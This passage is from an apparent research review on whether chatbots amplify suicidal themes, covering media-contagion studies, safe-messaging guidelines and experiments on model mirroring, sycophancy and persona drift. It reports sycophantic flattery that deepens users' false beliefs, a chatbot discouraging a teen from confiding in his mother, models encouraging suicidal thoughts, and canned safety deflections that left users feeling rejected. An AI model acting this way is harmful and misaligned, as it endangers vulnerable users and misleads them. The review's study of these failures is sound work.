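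The balance between mechanisms may differ from case to case. In the five months after Robin Williams died, suicides by the same method rose by 32% and those by all other methods by only 3%, according to *Suicides Spiked After Death of Robin Williams*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health. Death counts cannot show which mechanism affected any one person, and several may act together.

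People seem more likely to imitate real suicides than fictional ones, but fiction may also lead to imitation, which matters for chatbots. Studies of real suicides are about four times as likely to find imitation as studies of fictional ones, according to work by Stack that Domaradzki cites. One study found that a type of self-harm shown in the British hospital drama *Casualty* became 17% more common in the week after the broadcast, but another study of the series found no effect.

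### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Of the findings on media coverage, the effect of describing a method probably applies most directly to chatbots. A description can stay in a reader's mind whether it comes from a newspaper or a chatbot, and a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions. On this evidence, the 243 mentions of one method in Adam Raine's conversations are a clearer warning sign than the 1,275 mentions of suicide, since research on general coverage has not found that mentioning suicide is harmful in itself. The size of the risk in a private conversation is unknown, because the 30% figure comes from coverage of celebrity suicides.

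News coverage can make suicide seem normal by giving the impression that many people choose it. A chatbot could also do so by treating suicide as a reasonable answer to the user's own problems, using reasons the user has just supplied. That might be more persuasive than a story about a stranger, but researchers can't test this by counting deaths after news stories.

Identification and imitation apply less to chatbots than to media coverage. A chatbot that discusses the user's own thoughts may depict nobody who has died, which leaves the user no one to identify with and no act to copy. Both become more relevant if the user asks about a celebrity's suicide or wants help writing a story about a suicide. Users can also grow attached to the chatbot, as Zane Shamblin's family say he did. That attachment could make the chatbot's approval more influential, but this would be persuasion rather than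 imitation of a death.

Suicidal people often think in all-or-nothing terms, and in the Austrian study Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues suggested that articles written in the same way might confirm this thinking. They measured this style by comparing words of certainty, such as "proven", with words of doubt, such as "maybe". A larger share of words of certainty was associated with rises in suicide (a correlation of 0.13), but the link was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for other features. The idea is worth testing directly because a chatbot can mirror a user's state of mind in every reply, while a newspaper can match a reader's only by accident.

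Repeated coverage is harder to compare with chatbot use. When more suicides follow ten reports of a death than follow one report, the extra reports may have reached more people, or the same people may have read about the death repeatedly. Only the second possibility resembles a long conversation with a chatbot, and population studies do not separate the two. Most of these studies also measure effects over days or weeks, so they do not show what using a chatbot for four hours a day over several months would do.

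A chatbot could also be safer than a newspaper because it can respond to the user, while a newspaper cannot detect that a reader is in danger or adapt to them. A chatbot could tell a coping story suited to the user, but it has no recovery of its own to describe, which may matter. When Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues added trials in which professionals or peers gave the message, the pooled benefit fell from 0.22 to 0.13 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Open Access Government's *ChatGPT and suicide* (2025) similarly contrasts ChatGPT with digital prevention services, which can teach coping strategies and also let people reach another person by phone or message.

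The Werther effect applies directly to news about suicides linked to chatbots. Researchers writing in Stuff (2026) analysed 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots, some of which ended in suicide. Such articles can carry the same risks as other suicide coverage, especially if they repeat what the chatbot wrote about a method.

The before-and-after method is hard to apply to chatbots because private conversations differ in content and have no shared publication date. The nearest equivalent is the day a company releases or withdraws a model, which changes the replies that millions of people receive. But national suicide figures would reveal only a large effect, and if the change helped some users and harmed others, the total might stay the same.

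## Safe-messaging guidelines and trials of talking about suicide

Suicide-prevention organisations have turned the research on media coverage into advice, known as safe messaging, on how to speak and write about suicide. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Association for Suicide Prevention publish the best-known guide for journalists, *Preventing suicide* (2023), now in its fourth version. Many countries have their own, such as the American Recommendations for Reporting on Suicide. The closest equivalent for private messages and social media is *#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023), a guide for people aged 12 to 25 from the Australian youth mental health organisation Orygen.

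### What the guidelines ask

All three advise writers to leave out the method above all, as well as the place and the contents of any suicide note. If an editor decides a story must mention the method, WHO recommends doing so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. #chatsafe applies the same rule to hashtags, emojis and people's accounts of their own past attempts.

Other advice is about framing. Writers should not present suicide as a solution, a normal reaction to hardship, something romantic or the result of a single cause. They should write "died by suicide" instead of "committed suicide", which implies a crime, and avoid calling an attempt "successful" or "failed". Thorn and colleagues also warn against "they are in a better place now", which sounds kind but makes death seem like an answer to suffering.

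The guides also recommend adding facts about suicide, stories of people who coped, and information on where to find help. WHO suggests listing only a few services, since a long list can overwhelm a reader. It prefers stories about several survivors, because one heroic recovery may seem out of reach to someone in crisis.

WHO advises editors not to "unduly repeat" stories about suicide, and warns that flooding a community with reports can do harm even when the reports are educational or encourage people to seek help. This part of WHO's advice is the most relevant to whether a chatbot can amplify a theme.

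#chatsafe also covers conversations with someone who may be at risk. It suggests acknowledging the person's feelings, explaining what caused the worry, and letting them describe their experience in their own words. The conversation should end with encouragement to call a helpline or see a professional, and the friend can check in later.

This advice rests partly on expert opinion. For *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023), a panel of 29 professionals and a panel of 74 young people rated several hundred possible tips over two rounds. A tip passed if at least 80% of each panel approved it, and 191 passed. Such agreement shows that people who know the subject find a tip sensible, but trials are needed to establish whether it helps.

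### How TEMPOS turns the advice into a score

A group at Stanford University and a Californian county's suicide-prevention programme built a scale from the American recommendations. The Stanford Media and Mental Health Initiative's *Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide*, or TEMPOS, has ten criteria:

- how an article frames suicide
- whether its information is factual
- whether its language is free of stigma
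- how it treats the method and scene
- how it treats any suicide note
- its pictures
- its account of reasons and risk factors
- whether its language is sensational
- whether it glamorises suicide
- whether it lists sources of help

A rater gives 2 points for following a recommendation fully, 1 for following it partly and 0 for not following it. For framing, for example, an article earns 2 if it presents suicide as preventable and recovery as possible, 1 if it avoids presenting suicide as an escape but does not mention that help exists, and 0 if it presents suicide as a way out. The rater divides the points earned by the points available, leaving out criteria that do not apply. An article with 12 points on eight applicable criteria scores 12 out of 16, or 75%.

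In *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)*, Sorensen, Lien and colleagues (2022) scored 220 American news articles from the weeks around two celebrity suicides in 2018. The average score was 74.7%, with individual articles ranging from 5% to 100%. Articles did worst on listing sources of help, averaging 0.96 points out of 2.

Two raters scored each article and gave the same score 81% of the time. They agreed almost perfectly on details of the method, with a kappa of 0.94 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.38 for sensational language and only 0.17 for glamorising suicide. The last figure is low partly because so few articles glamorised suicide, but Sorensen and colleagues also note that abstract criteria require more judgement. Anyone who scores a chatbot's replies will face the same difficulty, since a subtle endorsement is harder to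 identify than a named method.

All ten criteria carry equal weight, so an article loses two points for describing a method in detail, the same as for leaving out sources of help. None of the criteria measures repetition, so a newspaper could break WHO's rule on repetition by running fifty articles about one death, and each could still score 100%.

### Do guidelines prevent suicides?

The best-known evidence comes from the Vienna subway. In mid-1987, after suicides there increased, the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines to the press and started a media campaign. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck found in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* that coverage changed markedly and that subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% from the first half of that year to the second. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* gives the numbers as 19 and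 3. They remained low until the study ended in 1996.

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If each of those 22 events had been equally likely to fall in either half of the year, independently of the others, a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. But according to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, the numbers had risen significantly towards the end of the period before the guidelines. Such peaks often subside on their own, although that would not easily explain nine years of low numbers.

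The study also had no similar subway without a campaign to compare against. The newspapers both reduced their coverage and changed its style, so the study cannot separate the two effects. An earlier analysis of the same subway found no significant link between clusters of suicides and media reports. Sonneck concluded in *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)* that if reports influence suicides at all, the influence is substantial only for particular methods.

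Results from the rest of Austria strengthen the case that the guidelines helped reduce suicides. Suicides fell most in regions where newspapers worked closely with the guidelines' developers. An improving economy or a new treatment would probably have reduced suicides in the other regions too.

Scotti Requena and colleagues found only three studies that compared suicide rates before and after guidelines were introduced, one from Austria and two from Canada. Across the three, the rate was 3% lower afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The researchers, several of whom had worked on the original studies, conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm. That is plausible given what the guidelines recommend, but the interval does not rule out a small increase in suicides.

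There is better evidence that guidelines change what journalists write. Across 12 studies, articles published after guidelines appeared were 33% more likely to follow the advice on leaving out the method. They were also better at educating readers and at not reducing suicide to one cause, but no better at avoiding prominent placement and repetition. In a Swiss study, the quality of reporting improved after guidelines appeared, but the number of articles about suicide rose (cited in Walter, Wathelet and colleagues, 2021, *A Short Media Training Session Is Effective in Reinforcing Psychiatrists’ Communication Skills*).

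### Trials of asking about suicide

None of these guidelines recommends avoiding the subject. WHO calls it a myth that talking about suicide encourages it, and researchers have tested that idea in randomised trials.

*Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005) studied 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State ("iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by care itself). The students completed two surveys two days apart. The first survey included questions about suicide for about half of them, chosen at random, and the second included those questions for everyone. If the questions planted the idea, the first group should have reported more suicidal thoughts in the second survey than the other students.

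Of the students who were asked about suicide in the first survey, 4.7% later reported having had suicidal thoughts since then, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups were about equally distressed straight after the first survey and two days later. Among students with symptoms of depression, those who had been asked about suicide were less distressed than those who had not. Among students who had previously attempted suicide, those who had been asked reported fewer suicidal thoughts.

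*Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (Crawford, Thana and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar trial of 443 general-practice patients with signs of depression. About two weeks later, patients who had been asked about suicide early had 12% lower odds of feeling that life was not worth living, but the confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore found no sign that asking early was harmful, but no firm evidence that it helped.

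Reviews have found similar results. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) found 13 relevant papers, none of which reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about suicide. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis, found a small reduction in such thoughts. Some studies in this literature had no comparison group, and people assessed at a bad moment often feel better later anyway. The evidence that asking is safe is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps.

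The #chatsafe panels nevertheless did not approve a tip to ask someone directly whether they are suicidal. Robinson and colleagues suggest that tips like this may have failed because they do not suit most situations. A teenager who asks a stranger online may not know what to do if the answer is yes. The published guide still explains that asking directly does not increase distress or risk.

These trials are compatible with the rise in suicides after celebrity coverage because they tested something very different. The students in Gould's trial answered a few questions about their own thoughts. Nobody described a method, told them about an admired person's death or suggested that suicide made sense. A caring question also lets someone disclose an existing danger. But a trial of one set of questions cannot show what happens when a listener returns to the subject in every reply for weeks.

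### When talking keeps distress going

Research on friendship comes closer to that situation. Psychologists call it "co-rumination" when two people keep going over the same problems, speculating about them and dwelling on bad feelings. *Prospective associations of co-rumination with friendship and emotional adjustment* (Rose, Carlson and Waller, 2007) followed 813 children and adolescents for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more developed more symptoms of depression and anxiety, and their friendships also became closer. Boys who co-ruminated more also developed closer friendships, but without the increase in symptoms.

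Young people who had more symptoms went on to co-ruminate more, so the influence seemed to run both ways. The study did not assign anyone to co-ruminate, so something else, such as trouble at home, might have increased both the talking and the symptoms. Still, it suggests that people can value conversations that are making them feel worse. If so, a user's satisfaction with a chatbot is poor evidence that the chatbot is containing a harmful theme.

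Reassurance-seeking is a related pattern, in which a person asks whether others really care about her, hears that they do, and soon asks again. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (Starr and Davila, 2008) combined 38 studies with almost 7,000 participants and found that reassurance-seeking had a correlation of 0.32 with depression and a weaker one, 0.14, with rejection by other people. These correlations do not establish whether reassurance-seeking or depression comes first, because depression can make people doubt that they are loved.

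Friends eventually get tired, change the subject or lose patience, whereas a chatbot can answer the same question at any hour, as often as the user asks. This might spare the user some painful rejections, but it also removes one of the things that normally end the cycle of asking.

### One worry in two conversations

Suppose a woman fails her driving test for the third time and tells a chatbot that she feels hopeless. In one version, the chatbot replies that failing again after so much practice must hurt. It says that nerves, traffic and a single weak skill can all contribute, and that many people pass on a later attempt. It adds that her instructor could go through the examiner's notes with her. When she writes that roundabouts frighten her, it helps her draft a message asking the instructor for a lesson on them.

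In the other version, the chatbot says so much hopelessness sounds hard to carry and asks what it feels like. She says it is worst in the morning. The chatbot says waking up to hopelessness must be hard and asks when else she notices it. Ten exchanges later they are still discussing how hopeless she feels, and neither has mentioned the instructor.

Neither conversation is about suicide, but the TEMPOS criteria can be adapted by replacing "suicide" with "hopelessness" and "mental health resources" with "help with driving". The three criteria on the method, the suicide note and pictures do not apply, which leaves seven criteria and 14 possible points.

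| Criterion | Moves towards help | Keeps restating |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 2 | 1 |
| Factual information | 2 | 1 |
| Language free of stigma | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons and risk factors | 2 | 1 |
| No sensational language | 2 | 2 |
| No glamorising | 2 | 2 |
| Sources of help | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13 of 14 (93%)** | **9 of 14 (64%)** |

The first conversation loses a point because it names only one source of help. The second earns nearly two-thirds of the points because the chatbot never speculates, judges or dramatises. The chatbot also follows much of the #chatsafe advice by acknowledging her feelings and letting her explain them in her own words. But it doesn't encourage her to get help, and it fails to follow WHO's warning against undue repetition.

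The second conversation would score 64% whether it lasted two exchanges or fifty. The first would still score 93% if the user later asked for a soup recipe and the chatbot brought up her driving instructor again. A score for the content of replies doesn't capture these problems, so it has to be combined with a measure of how often the chatbot returns to the theme and whether the chatbot or the user brings it up.

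### From newspapers to private conversations

The journalists' guidelines fit chatbots less well, apart from the advice on methods and on presenting suicide as a solution, because journalists write for a large audience in which most people are not suicidal. A journalist can decide not to run a story, but a chatbot has to respond once a user raises the subject. WHO tells newspapers not to publish suicide notes, and there is a similar reason for chatbots not to write them. But if a user shows a chatbot a note, ignoring it would mean ignoring a sign of danger.

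#chatsafe is a closer match, but it is written for friends. It tells them that they need not provide therapy and may end the conversation at any time, while OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to quit. It also advises people under 18 not to keep conversations about suicide secret, even if someone asks them to, and to tell a trusted adult. By that standard, ChatGPT's advice to Adam Raine to avoid opening up to his mother was a clear failure. Checking in later is harder to translate. From a friend, one message the next day shows concern, but a chatbot that checks in during every conversation could keep the theme going.

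Several recent projects use AI to apply the guidelines for journalists to news articles. *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage* (Levi-Belz and Elyoseph, 2026) describes a system that scores and rewrites articles according to the WHO advice. On 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French, its scores agreed well with those of human experts (an intraclass correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). Reporting on Suicide, the website of the American recommendations, offers journalists a free AI tool for checking their work. These systems suggest that software can apply much of the advice to a single text, but they don't check conversations.

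The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed for chatbots. Its criteria include whether a chatbot recognises a possible risk of suicide, asks about it and guides the user towards human help. Asking about risk is essential in a private conversation, but the TEMPOS criteria do not include it because a newspaper cannot ask its readers.

Strict rules can also do harm if a chatbot follows them by avoiding the subject. A user who discloses suicidal thoughts for the first time may receive a standard paragraph and a phone number, and conclude that even a chatbot won't discuss it. *"It happened to be the perfect thing"* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Some were upset when a safety response interrupted a conversation, and felt rejected. Nineteen volunteers cannot show how common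 this is, but the concern fits #chatsafe's warning that people who feel judged may become more isolated and less willing to seek help.

The guidelines do not require such a response. In #chatsafe, the referral comes after the friend has listened. If someone is in immediate danger, getting help quickly takes priority. Otherwise, a chatbot can ask what has happened, give a crisis line number and stay in the conversation while the user decides whether to call.

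## Experiments on models: repetition, mirroring and agreement

A chatbot produces each reply from the conversation so far, so one mention of a theme can lead to more. In the picnic example, the woman mentions once that it might rain, which makes related words such as "umbrella" and "shelter" more likely in the next reply. If the chatbot then brings up rain itself, the following reply draws on two mentions. When she adds that it always rains on her birthday, a chatbot whose training rewarded agreement may confirm it, and later replies draw on that confirmation too. Researchers can study these steps separately because they choose what text the model receives in an experiment.

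### Repetition

Language models learn to continue patterns, and a repeated sentence is a very simple pattern. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and measured how likely it was to repeat the sentence's words. After one repetition, more than 90% of the words had become more likely. Their probability kept rising with almost every further repetition, then levelled off. This happened even with strings of randomly chosen words.

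Repetition raised a sentence's probability fastest when that probability was already high. A model's own sentences usually start with a high probability because it writes by choosing likely words. It can therefore write a sentence, repeat it, and become more likely to repeat it with each copy. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

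This is an old result from a small model, about a hundredth the size of the largest ones in the mirroring experiments below. The loops appeared when the model always picked the most likely next word, and adding some randomness makes them rarer. Xu and colleagues also reduced them by training the model on artificial repetitions with a penalty for continuing them. A current chatbot is unlikely to get stuck on one sentence, but it can return to a theme repeatedly without reusing a sentence. The experiment is still useful because it isolates one way a chatbot's earlier output influences what it writes next, an effect researchers have since tried to estimate from real chat logs.

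### Mirroring the user

The text that a model continues also includes the user's words. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how far ChatGPT and its users adopt each other's vocabulary in a large collection of real conversations. A speaker's score for a word is how often they use it right after the other speaker has used it, minus how often they use it overall. If ChatGPT used the word "rain" in 10% of all its replies but in 54% of its replies to messages containing the word, its score would be 0.44.

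Across 100 common nouns, ChatGPT's average score in English was 0.44, about three times the users' 0.14. People talking to other people scored between 0.10 and 0.13, so the users behaved much as they would with a person. ChatGPT also scored about twice as high as users on small words such as pronouns and articles. It mirrored users more than they mirrored it in all eight languages Blevins examined. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

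Some of this mirroring is needed to answer the question, because a useful reply about rain has to mention rain. An experiment can allow for that by comparing a model's reply with a person's at the same point in a conversation. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models replace one speaker's lines in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. In 79% of comparisons, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the person had. Larger models mostly mirrored less than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests and hold conversations, mostly mirrored less than models without that training. But they repeated more proper nouns, which could matter if a user keeps naming the neighbour he believes is following him.

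*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) reanalysed the everyday dialogues. On average, every model's replies were closer to the previous line in both wording and meaning than the human replies. The instruction-tuned models also shared more grammatical patterns with the previous line, but largely because their replies used more varied grammar. Among replies with equally varied grammar, the instruction-tuned models reused fewer patterns than the versions without that training.

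Long messages can also make a model seem to mirror its partner's vocabulary. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific (2026)*, model agents played a game in which partners describe things to each other. Their messages were about eight times as long as people's, and they shared much of their vocabulary even with agents they had never played with. The researchers attributed this overlap to shared training and wordiness. A chatbot's use of a user's words is therefore weak evidence that it has adapted to that user, unless the comparison accounts for message length and subject.

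The more important question for amplification is whether mirroring increases over a conversation. Blevins found no consistent increase in conversations of two to ten turns. Only 10 of 32 trends were statistically significant, and some of those were decreases. ChatGPT mirrored its users strongly from the start and continued at about the same rate. Blevins points out that steady mirroring can still make the user's and chatbot's language more alike overall.

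Other studies suggest that alignment carries over from one turn to the next, at least briefly. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that alignment in one turn predicted alignment in the next about nine times as strongly in conversations with AI as in conversations between people. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) tracked emotional tone while people and a model wrote together. The model's tone moved in the same direction as the person's on 59% of turns, and the person's tone followed the model's on 49%. The runs in which the model followed the person were much too short to be a runaway spiral, lasting about two turns on average and never more than seven.

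A model's stance can also change a good deal over a long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts that argued for the opposing side. The GPT-5 figure alone does not establish sycophancy, because it does not show whether the answers moved towards the user's views.

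### How training can favour agreement

Sycophancy was a known problem before the recent reports of delusions. Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often abandoned a correct answer when the user merely asked "Are you sure?", as Jain, Park and colleagues recount in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). Researchers commonly attribute this to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards replies with high scores.

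The score usually combines several signals, and their relative weights can decide whether flattery is rewarded. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering, half-accurate reply scores 0.5 and 1. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total, the correction scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.60, but if accuracy makes up only 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.64. Flattery can therefore be rewarded without anyone asking for it, as long as users like it and their approval is weighted too heavily.

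OpenAI described similar behaviour in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The release began on April 24 and reached all users the next day. OpenAI could see a problem by Sunday, April 27, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

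The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, which outsiders cannot verify without the training data and the weights of the signals.

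The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

### Tests with repeated pressure

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations that test how long a model holds out against a user who keeps disagreeing. In the debate part, the model has to defend an assigned position while the user says four times, in identical words and without giving reasons, that he disagrees. A model that changes sides has therefore responded to pressure alone. In the other parts, the user keeps pushing a stereotype or a false assumption, adding personal experience, claims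 that others agree, or supposed evidence.

The main score, called Turn of Flip, is roughly the number of turns before the model gives way, so a score near 5 means that it almost never did. Hong and colleagues tested 17 models, including these:

| Model | Debate | Stereotype | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
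| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

Larger models held out longer than smaller ones from the same family, and models trained to reason step by step generally did better than ordinary instruction-tuned models. But success in the debate did not carry over to the other parts of the test. GPT-4o held an assigned position through nearly the whole debate but stopped challenging a stereotype after little more than one turn. People with delusions often build false beliefs into their questions, which may be harder for a model to resist than open disagreement.

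A fixed script cannot react to what the model writes, and counting changes of position does not distinguish giving in from changing one's mind for a good reason. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a simulated user who adapts to each reply over five exchanges, which the paper counts as ten turns. In one example, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should not agree just because he insists, but it should agree if he shows it a message in which the colleague admits it.

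Among current models, Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of 390 scenarios about sycophancy, GPT-6-Astra in 27.4%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 42.3%, GLM 5.3 in 55.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. The models most often failed by giving in to pressure, and none failed by refusing to accept good new evidence. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so these rates do not measure how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use.

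Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up over turns, because 94% of the failures that the LLM judge cited came after the first reply. However, each conversation has five replies, so 80% of failures would come after the first even if they were spread evenly. Among the most severe failures, 99% came after the first reply, which is better evidence of a build-up. But the simulated user often pushes harder as the conversation goes on, so the rise may be due to this pressure rather than the conversation's length.

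Instructions can make a model less sycophantic but also less likely to acknowledge users' feelings. With a system prompt to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in 110 other scenarios, which tested whether it acknowledged the user's feelings, failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy failures to 24.9% without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

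### Memory and long conversations

Real users return to chatbots over weeks, and many chatbots keep notes about them. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, averaging 90 requests each. They then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without this chat history, and used an LLM judge to check whether the advice ever suggested that the user was in the wrong. They adapted the test from Cheng and colleagues, who have also studied how advice that affirms the user affects people.

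A short profile summarising the user, like the notes a memory feature keeps, had the largest effect on several models. It increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. A profile did not significantly change Llama 4 Scout's agreement, but the user's full conversations increased it by 25%. Artificial conversations unrelated to the user also increased it by 15%, so some of the effect may come simply from having more text to process.

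Memory can also carry a theme from one conversation into later ones. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes software that extracts short notes from one conversation, later retrieves those that seem relevant, and inserts them into the text for a new one. A fear the user mentioned once in March could therefore reappear in May without her raising it. The study concludes that memory systems may increase sycophancy. OpenAI writes that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that the company has no evidence of a broad increase.

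### Drift in the chatbot's character

A model trained to behave like a helpful assistant can also play other characters, such as a poet, a prophet or a ghost. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the assistant's character during a conversation. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, because outsiders can inspect their internal calculations. They recorded these calculations while each model played up to 275 characters, then compared the average with calculations recorded when the same model behaved normally. The difference gave them a scale, the Assistant Axis, for how assistant-like any reply is.

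Simulated users then held 100 conversations with each model on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their normal character during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Messages in which users revealed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model about its inner experience were especially likely to cause this shift.

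In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and said family members were worried. Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality and later called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama claimed a special relationship with a distressed simulated user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues replayed both conversations with the same user messages but kept the models from drifting beyond a set point on the scale. This time Qwen did not reinforce the delusion, and Llama recognised the distress.

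Since the user's messages were the same, the replays are good evidence that the drift contributed to the harmful replies. But they are a few selected cases, and none of the three models was among the most advanced. Distance from the assistant is also not harmful in itself, since a demon persona gives many more harmful answers than an angel persona that is about equally far from it.

The drift also depended mainly on the user's latest message, whose content explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was. In a conversation where Qwen had been playing a criminal, a few ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to its normal range. A distressed user may never make such a request, and the chatbot's last reply can influence what she writes next, so the conversation can keep drifting even if the model would recover if the subject changed.

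### Can an ideally rational user be misled?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to test whether a careful person would be safe from a flattering chatbot. The person in the model is an ideal Bayesian, someone who always changes her beliefs by exactly the amount the evidence justifies, given what she assumes about its source.

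Suppose she wonders whether a vaccine is dangerous. It is safe, but she starts out thinking it is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In each round, she says either "dangerous" or "safe", and the probability that she says "dangerous" equals her current belief that it is. The chatbot then looks up two facts and reports one, and she updates her belief. Each fact is only weak evidence, with a 60% chance of being worrying if the vaccine is dangerous and a 40% chance if it is safe.

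An impartial chatbot picks one of its two facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, and invents it if necessary. She believes that the chatbot is impartial. A worrying report therefore multiplies her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5:

- At the start, her odds are 1 to 1, or 50%.
- After one worrying report, they are 1.5 to 1, or 60%.
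- After two, they are 2.25 to 1, or 69%.
- After twelve, they are about 130 to 1, or just over 99%.

A reassuring report divides her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 1.5. Because the vaccine is safe, an impartial chatbot gives reassuring reports 60% of the time, and over many rounds she will almost certainly learn the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives her a worrying report every time she says "dangerous", which makes her more likely to say it again.

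Banning invented facts does not solve the problem. When she says "dangerous", a sycophantic chatbot restricted to the truth can still report a worrying fact unless both of its facts are reassuring. Both are reassuring 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so she hears a worrying fact the other 64%. When she says "safe", she hears one only if both facts are worrying, which happens 16% of the time. At 50% belief in the danger, reassuring reports are therefore more common overall. But three worrying reports at the start would raise her belief to 77%, and above about 71% worrying reports become more common. From there, her belief tends to keep growing even though every report is true.

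Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. With one that always flattered and could invent facts, half did, and the other half became equally sure of the truth. Even a chatbot that flattered in only 10% of rounds caused a significant increase. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled fewer users, so fitting replies to the user's opinion adds to the effect of the false facts.

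The effect comes mostly from the user's mistaken belief that the chatbot is impartial, since her reasoning is otherwise perfect. If she knew that the chatbot would invent support for anything she said, she would learn nothing from its reports and stay at 50%. If she knew that it always picked the most agreeable true fact, a worrying report would multiply her odds by 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.3, and a reassuring one would count much more heavily than if she thought the chatbot was impartial.

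When Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, far fewer conversations ended in false certainty. Some still did, and when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, this happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user could easily detect the flattery. Real people may be less careful. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two ChatGPT users who developed delusions, both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but kept believing it.

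The model leaves out a lot, including friends, newspapers and any other source that might correct the user, and its 60% and 40% figures are arbitrary. It cannot be used to estimate how many people will develop false beliefs, but it shows that a belief can grow in this way without illness or poor reasoning.

### Growth, persistence and newer models

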